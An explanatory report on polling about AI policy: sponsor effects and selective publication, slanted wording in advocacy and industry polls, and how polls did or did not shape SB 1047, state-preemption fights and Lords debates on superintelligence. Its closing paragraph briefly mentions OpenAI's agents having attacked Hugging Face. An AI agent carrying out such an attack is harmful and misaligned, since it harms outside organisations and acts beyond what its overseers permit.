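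Researchers know most about sponsor effects in election polls, because they can check those polls against the vote. FiveThirtyEight, an American election forecasting site, used to warn readers that a poll released by a campaign was typically about 4 or 5 points too favourable to that campaign's candidate. Campaigns have little reason to mislead themselves, and "who will you vote for?" is a hard question to slant, so much of this bias probably comes from releasing favourable polls and withholding unfavourable ones.

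Policy polls can't be checked against an election result, and sponsors have far more freedom in how they word them, so one would expect larger sponsor effects than in election polls. The few comparisons available for AI suggest that these effects vary widely, from around 10 points for AIPI to more than 50 for the Chamber of Commerce. These comparisons involve only a handful of polls, and none separates the effect of money from differences in samples and subjects.

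Selective publication also happens when nobody has paid for a particular answer. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), writing in *Science*, followed 221 studies from a programme that lets academics put experiments into national surveys. The programme kept a record of every study it had run, published or not. Studies with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than studies with null results. The researchers hadn't written up most of the null results.

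These academics weren't lobbying anyone, and presumably left their null results unpublished just because they found them boring. An organisation that needs headlines and donations has stronger reasons to do the same.

### What the sponsors disclose

Most of these polls have a named sponsor and fielding firm. They differ mainly in how much of the questionnaire and results is public.

| Poll | Sponsor | Fielding firm | Published material |
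|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023, superintelligence | AIPI | YouGov | Full toplines |
| May 2024, SB 1047 | CAIS Action Fund | David Binder Research | Wording and level of support, but not opposition |
| August 2024, SB 1047 | California Chamber of Commerce | Bold Decision | Wording and results of five questions |
| September 2024, SB 1047 | Economic Security Project Action | YouGov | Questions and percentages |
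| Autumn 2025, advanced AI | FLI | Bryson Gillette | Long report of findings |
| Autumn 2025, 21 countries | Google | Ipsos | Report of findings |

AIPI is among the most open of these sponsors about its questions. It is harder to say whether it discloses enough about its money, because it's unclear whether AAPOR's rule on naming the original source of funding covers general grants, which pay for everything a group does. Tallinn's grants are listed on the fund's website, but few people who see a poll in the news will look there.

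The worst cases are those with no named client, such as Engagious's dial tests. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* makes a related complaint about election spending, arguing that Public First Action, a group on the safety side, uses its 501(c)(4) status to obscure its donors, while its chief opponent, the industry-backed Leading the Future, is more open about its own. Safety groups that ask AI companies for transparency are in a weak position to defend such secrecy.

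### Polls paid for by industry

Google has paid Ipsos for large international surveys on AI several years running. In January 2025, Google and Ipsos reported that 57% of respondents across 21 countries were more excited than concerned about AI, while 43% were more concerned. Ipsos repeated the survey that autumn.

Google named itself and its pollster, so the sponsorship is clear. The question is weaker, because its two answers add up to 100%, which leaves no option for people who are equally excited and concerned. When Pew asked a similar question in 25 countries in spring 2025 and offered that option, 42% of people in the typical (median) country were equally excited and concerned, 34% were more concerned, and 16% were more excited.

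Google's question therefore has the same fault as AIPI's question about whether AI should go faster or slower. In each case, the missing option made a divided or indifferent public appear to side with the sponsor. The missing option can't fully explain Google's result, because only about a third of the people in Pew's survey who leaned one way were more excited. The two surveys also covered different countries, and people in poorer countries with fast-growing economies tend to be keener on AI. A company that wants a favorable global average can get one by including more of those countries, which isn't necessarily dishonest.

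A funder's interests can also affect which subjects a poll covers. A company that sells AI products has more reason to ask how people use them and what they hope to gain than to ask whether they would support a law that restricts the company.

Industry also has far more to spend. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* reports the launch of a $100 million pro-AI super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections), about 26 times AIPI's budget for 2026. The Center is a party to the dispute, and the money is mostly for influencing elections, not for public polls. But a campaign that size almost certainly commissions private polls, and it has no duty to publish unfavorable ones.

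### Would unpublished polls settle it?

Defenders of advocacy polls rightly reply that funding is a reason to check a poll, but doesn't prove it wrong. Anyone who rejects AIPI's topline results because of Tallinn's funding, without finding fault with the questions, would also have to reject the Google survey and most of what is known about public opinion on any controversial subject.

Readers can check only what a sponsor publishes. They can spot a slanted question in the toplines, but they have no way to examine a poll that was never released. AIPI could afford to run some polls and not publish them. If it spent half of the $970,000 on polls at an assumed $20,000 each, it could run 24 a year.

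To settle the matter, AIPI would have to release a list of every survey it has run since 2023, with the dates, questions and results. With AIPI's permission, its polling firms could confirm from their own records that the list was complete. The charge of selective publication would be largely right if the list contained a batch of unreleased polls with small majorities or none, or the same question asked several times with only the best answer made public. If the unreleased polls looked much like the released ones, critics would have to drop the charge. A simpler option for future polls is to deposit each questionnaire in a public archive before the interviews start, so that anyone could notice if the results never appeared. The Chamber and Google could do the same.

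No critic seems to have found an unfavourable poll that AIPI suppressed. AIPI and FLI have also published results that were inconvenient for them, such as how few voters cared about their representative's position on SB 1047, and how many people want AI to cure diseases. These results make wholesale suppression less likely, but they come from polls whose main findings suited their sponsors. A poll with a disappointing main finding could still have gone unpublished.

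## How did policymakers use the numbers?

Groups pay for polls on AI partly so that officials will act on them. AIPI, for example, tells donors that its polls show elected officials what voters want. But clear examples of officials citing these polls are hard to find, and in the best-documented case, the official didn't name a poll. Several polls aimed at particular politicians came from groups that campaign about children or the power of tech companies, not from AI safety groups.

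### Wiener's claim and Newsom's veto

In August 2024, the California Senate gave final approval to SB 1047, an AI bill written by Senator Scott Wiener. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, a press release from his office, said that polls had "repeatedly shown overwhelming, bipartisan support" for the bill, and that tech workers were even more likely than other people to support it. The release gave no figures and named no pollster, so readers couldn't look up the questions.

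"Repeatedly" is fair, since the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) and one of the bill's co-sponsors had published four polls with majorities in favour by then. "Overwhelming, bipartisan" is an exaggeration. In July, AIPI found that Democrats supported the bill by 71% to 10%, but Republicans only by 44% to 33%, with 23% unsure. A few weeks later, AIPI's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* reported Republican support of 57%, a majority that few people would call overwhelming.

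The claim about tech workers probably comes from the July poll too. In the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI SB1047 California Poll Croostabs* (2024), 64% of people who worked in tech supported the bill, compared with 58% of people who didn't. That gap could easily be due to chance. If 150 of the 1,000 respondents worked in tech, for example, the margin of error on the difference would be about 8 points. On another question in the same poll, tech workers were slightly less supportive than everyone else (71% compared with 75%). It would have been safer to say that tech workers supported the bill about as much as other Californians did.

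Wiener had recently called the Chamber of Commerce's poll a push poll because of its wording. He was right to examine that question closely, but his own office's claim didn't include any question wording for readers to check.

The bill's supporters made larger claims than Wiener did. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said the July poll confirmed how "united" voters and policymakers were in supporting the bill, though AIPI had polled only voters. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by Wiener's office, Nathan Calvin of the CAIS Action Fund said that the vast majority of Californians supported the bill and that it was "great to see lawmakers agree". His statement does not show that polling influenced lawmakers, or that they had seen any.

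The Senate votes show little sign that the polls influenced senators. The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill by 32 votes to 1, according to The American Prospect, and the final version by 29 to 9. Opposition among senators grew while AIPI was reporting rising public support.

Some politicians who opposed the bill acted before they could have used the Chamber's published result. Eight Democrats in Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 15 August to urge a veto, and Nancy Pelosi came out against the bill the next day. The Chamber did not start promoting its poll until just before the final votes at the end of the month.

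The last poll before the veto was aimed at Newsom. Economic Security Project Action reported that 80% of registered voters nationwide wanted him to sign the bill. Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) mentions neither polls nor public opinion. He objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, when a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also worried that it would give the public "a false sense of security".

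Someone can want safety tests and still think the bill applies them to the wrong models, so a poll showing support for the tests doesn't answer this objection. Newsom may have seen the polls and discussed them in private, but he evidently didn't think he had to explain in public why he was going against a reported 80% of voters.

Newsom agreed with the bill's supporters on one point, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress didn't act. In AIPI's poll with Dean Ball, more people held that view than wanted to leave AI to the federal government, but Newsom's message doesn't suggest that he got the idea from a poll.

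*Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by Wiener's office, repeated his staff's two sentences about polling. By then his staff had much better evidence, because a critic of the bill had helped write the questions for the joint poll and 62% had still supported the bill. Citing that poll would have been more persuasive than using the word "overwhelming".

### Blocking state AI laws

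In May 2025 the US House of Representatives narrowly passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI laws. A week later, while the Senate was considering the bill, Common Sense Media published a poll of 1,022 voters by Echelon Insights. Common Sense Media, a non-profit best known for rating films and apps for families, was leading a coalition of 77 organisations against the ban. This was therefore an advocacy poll, though its sponsor was mainly worried about children.

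Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59% of voters opposed putting the ban in the budget bill. Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. These are probably the most useful figures in the release, because they concern what the Senate was about to decide.

The release also reports a much larger number, the 81% who agreed that AI's advances are exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". This is an agree/disagree statement with no opposing case, and "force" and "sit on the sidelines" are not neutral. At least 22% of the sample must have agreed with it without opposing the ban. In another question, 70% said Congress shouldn't block state laws because doing so could roll back protections for children. That wording also gives respondents a reason to say yes and none to say no.

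In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI laws. The vote was far more one-sided than public opinion. If Republican senators had divided in the same way as Republican voters in the Echelon poll, more than a dozen of them would have backed the ban, so something besides voters' views must have mattered to them. They may have been persuaded by an argument that James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, made alongside the poll, that the ban did not belong in a budget bill. A senator could accept that without caring what voters thought of AI. The size of the vote therefore doesn't show that the poll had an effect, which would take evidence from senators' own speeches or letters.

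Opposition in the polls also didn't end the attempts to block state laws. In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, an Institute for Family Studies report on a later survey, Toscano and Stone (2026) write that Republican leaders had failed twice to get such a measure into bills that Congress had to pass. President Trump then signed an executive order telling two officials to propose a national framework that would be "minimally burdensome" for AI companies.

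One of those officials, David Sacks, had himself publicly cited a poll to argue the opposite case when he blamed donors' propaganda for Americans' dislike of AI.

### Was the family institute's survey neutral?

Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, most of them in six states, five of which vote Republican. They found that 62% wanted states to be able to make their own rules for AI in homes and businesses. Although their institute had campaigned against blocking state laws, they say they made every question as neutral as they could. Their evidence is that several respondents complained that the survey was biased in favour of AI. This is weak evidence, because people who hate AI may find a neutral survey too kind to it, and people with strong feelings are the most likely to write comments.

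The questions are better evidence, and they are mixed. In one, people chose whether to describe AI as "a big threat", "concerning", "intriguing" or "exciting". Toscano and Stone report that 71% hold a negative view, but about half of those chose "concerning", which someone who expects AI to do a lot of good and wants companies to be careful could also choose.

They also tested quotes from well-known people, removing the names and shuffling the order. This is a sensible way to stop people from backing their own side. But some quotes were much easier to agree with than others. Pope Leo's said that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment", which AI companies would be unlikely to dispute, and 60% agreed. The quote from the investor Marc Andreessen called AI possibly the best thing our civilisation has ever created and its development a moral obligation, and 32% agreed while 31%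 disagreed.

Milder arguments for AI did better. 38% of respondents agreed with Sam Altman's quote about faster scientific progress, and 18% disagreed. Toscano and Stone conclude that Americans are "skeptical of accelerationism", but more respondents agreed (35%) than disagreed (21%) even with Sacks's accelerationist call to remove "red tape" so that American companies can win.

The advocacy polls' finding on state laws is easier to believe because the same side led in YouGov's independent poll, though by only 9 points. A senator who read the advocacy polls would know which side was ahead but might overestimate how many voters had made up their minds.

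### Polls aimed at named politicians

Some groups have also polled voters about particular politicians. One was Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who chaired the House's AI task force. Toscano and Stone say he is known to work closely with the industry. In May 2026, Public Policy Polling surveyed 866 likely voters in his district for the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns to hold big technology companies to account.

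The Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte’s Constituents Oppose Congressman’s Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) gives results on three policies, in percentages.

| Policy | Oppose it | Less likely to support a candidate who backs it |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening California's laws on catastrophic risk from AI | 56 | 43 |
| Weakening California's laws on chatbots | 58 | 53 |
| Faster permits for data centres, bypassing local communities | 60 | 56 |

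If the pollster used the word "weaken", it may have influenced these answers. Obernolte would presumably say he wants one national standard, not weak laws. The release also leaves out how many people supported each policy, so readers need the full results to calculate the lead.

On chatbots and data centres, nearly everyone who opposed the policy also said it would count against a candidate. Opposition to weaker laws was about as high on catastrophic risk, the subject that AI safety groups care about most, but the share of people who said it would count against a candidate was 13 points lower than the share who opposed the policy.

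Even the 43% overstates the danger to Obernolte. A lifelong Democrat in his district who has never considered voting for him will probably say that his position on AI makes her less likely to support him, but he won't lose a vote. He could lose votes only among people who would otherwise have voted for him, and the release has no separate figure for them.

Democrats have been targets too. In December 2025 the progressive campaign group Demand Progress published a Tavern Research poll of 2,257 likely voters about the party's leaders in Congress, Chuck Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks on AI* reports that 56% of Democrats and 62% of independents wanted the two leaders to work to stop Republicans from blocking state AI laws.

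In the same poll, 61% of Democrats said they would be less likely to support a Democratic member of Congress who voted to block state laws. That is more than the share who wanted their leaders to fight for the issue. The difference is odd if respondents would really withdraw their support, but it makes sense if "less likely" is just an easy way to express disapproval.

Jeffries had avoided taking a position earlier that week, saying the issue "hasn't been brought to the leadership level yet". Demand Progress used the poll to argue that this wasn't good enough. Jeffries spoke before the poll came out, so his answer doesn't show whether he would have ignored it.

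None of these sponsors is an AI safety group in the usual sense. The Tech Oversight Project and Demand Progress campaign against the power of big technology companies, Common Sense Media campaigns for children, and the Institute for Family Studies mostly writes about families, though it has received a grant from Jaan Tallinn's fund. Polls that embarrass an AI company's allies therefore often come from outside the AI safety movement.

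### Superintelligence in the British Parliament

British politicians could cite polling on superintelligence. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to ban it, commissioned a YouGov poll in January 2025. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 87% of respondents supported a safety regime for AI development, 73% favoured "halting the quick development of superintelligence", and 60% supported prohibiting AI that is smarter than humans.

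The 73% may include people who want superintelligence to arrive slowly, since they could also agree to halt its *quick* development. The 60% is a clearer measure of support for a ban, and it was the lowest figure in ControlAI's summary. *Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI*, TIME's report on the poll (Perrigo, 2025), used the proposed ban for its headline and contrasted the public's views with the government's less strict position.

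A year later, the House of Lords held two debates on the subject, but no one in either debate cited ControlAI's poll or any other poll of the public. On 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax urged the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and to seek an international ban. Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, shows that he thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech and that Baroness Ritchie credited the group's "helpful briefings". On 29 January, Lord Hunt asked about an international moratorium, and he and Baroness Foster also thanked ControlAI (Hansard, 2026).

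The peers relied on experts and company bosses, quoting Geoffrey Hinton, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the director general of MI5. They also cited surveys, but none of the public. Lord Clement-Jones gave figures on AI use and skills among engineering employers. Lord Strasburger said that in a 2022 survey, probably the one by AI Impacts, a majority of AI researchers had put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more.

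When speakers did mention public opinion, they treated it as something for the government to shape. Baroness Harding praised the Warnock committee, which advised on embryo research in the 1980s, for managing to "settle public opinion on what ought to be done". She wanted something similar for AI. Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government on 29 January, said public trust was vital to getting people to adopt the technology.

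Members of the Lords don't face elections, so they have less reason than MPs to cite voters. This makes two Lords debates weak evidence about Parliament as a whole, but they do show a campaign group influencing what politicians said without using its poll.

ControlAI also drew up the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced. Bills like this one, which come from individual members and not the government, very rarely become law, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Still, writing a bill for an MP is a much more direct form of influence than publishing a poll result.

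Another speaker in Parliament came closer to citing opinion research. While calling for a law on AI, the speaker quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, as saying that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes", but gave no number (Westminster Brief). The quote may be based on the surveys in Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*. In a 2024 survey, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up 10 points from the previous survey. A poll of 1,928 adults followed in late 2025. These surveys are about regulating AI in general, so they offer little support for a ban on superintelligence.

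### Why a majority may not move votes

The simplest explanation for politicians' lack of interest is that AI matters less to voters than many other issues. A voter can sincerely want safety tests for AI and still choose a candidate because of taxes, abortion or the price of food. Blue Rose ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues in early 2026. In AIPI's July 2024 poll, 47% of Californians said their representative's support for SB 1047 would make no difference to their vote.

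Toscano and Stone similarly found that 38% of parents who were registered to vote worried about what AI would do to their children's job prospects. That was behind health (51%), crime (50%) and the quality of education (47%), but ahead of climate change (21%). Toscano and Stone point out that most parents had hardly heard of AI three years earlier, so the worry has risen quickly. But this worry is about jobs, and a politician could respond to it with a training scheme and no AI law.

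Many people's fear of AI is also less urgent than the large majorities for regulation might suggest. When Toscano and Stone asked people how worried they were that AI would take their own jobs within two years, 47% weren't worried at all and 27% were fairly or very worried.

The researchers also tried to measure the effect on votes directly. They asked each person to consider a Democratic or Republican candidate for Congress in their own district who held one position on AI, and to say whether that position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. They chose the party and position at random.

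Supporting liability for AI companies for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Support for blocking state AI laws hurt Republicans in the 17 states where Trump did best, but not in the rest of the country. In the states where he did worst, Republican voters favoured Republican candidates who wanted to block state laws. This is hard to reconcile with the report's claim that there are "absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners for elected officials".

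Toscano and Stone warn that what people say about changing their vote "should be taken with a grain of salt". Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because it only shows that a candidate's position changes what people tell a pollster when the question mentions nothing else about the candidate. In a real campaign, the same people would hear about many other issues and already know which party they preferred.

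Voters may also support an idea in a survey but balk when they have to act on it. Nearly half of American adults have told pollsters they would ban factory farming, and most of them presumably still eat meat from factory farms. The gap may be smaller for AI, since a pause wouldn't require most people to change their habits. But opponents of a real pause would have months to explain its possible downsides, and the lead for SB 1047 shrank when the joint poll gave people more reasons to oppose it.

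Some politicians agree with the majority of the public that a halt is desirable but think it won't work. Showing them that 73% of the public wanted one wouldn't answer their objections. In the Lords debate, Baroness Neville-Jones called a moratorium "highly desirable" but didn't think it possible in the short term, because the United States wouldn't cooperate while Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko thought it would be unenforceable. Lord Markham worried that a one-sided moratorium would let North Korea or al-Qaeda develop the technology first.

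American policy has also not matched what poll respondents wanted. Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports that 68% of voters in AIPI's June 2026 poll, including 64% of Republicans, wanted a formal government review of the most advanced models before their release. About a week before the interviews, Trump had signed an order that asked but did not require companies to submit their models.

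Public opinion has had the clearest effect on data centres. On 2 June 2026 voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on them, reportedly the first passed by ballot in any American city. Gallup had found in a survey published in May that 70% of Americans opposed data centres in their own communities, and more than half of all respondents were strongly opposed. The vote in this one city matched the majority view in the national poll. Local governments elsewhere have passed temporary bans, but attempts at statewide bans have mostly failed.

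People can see a data centre from their street and may pay for it in their electricity bills, and a city council can refuse permission for it. None of this is true of superintelligence. The vote in Monterey Park is therefore weak evidence of whether Americans would vote for a pause in AI development, even though news reports could describe both as a backlash against AI.

The elections of 3 November 2026 will be the first national ones since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The results may not show much about how much AI matters to voters, because both sides of the AI debate are spending money on candidates, who will win or lose for many other reasons. Surveys that ask people which issues decided their vote, without mentioning AI, would be more informative than a count of winning candidates who favour regulation.
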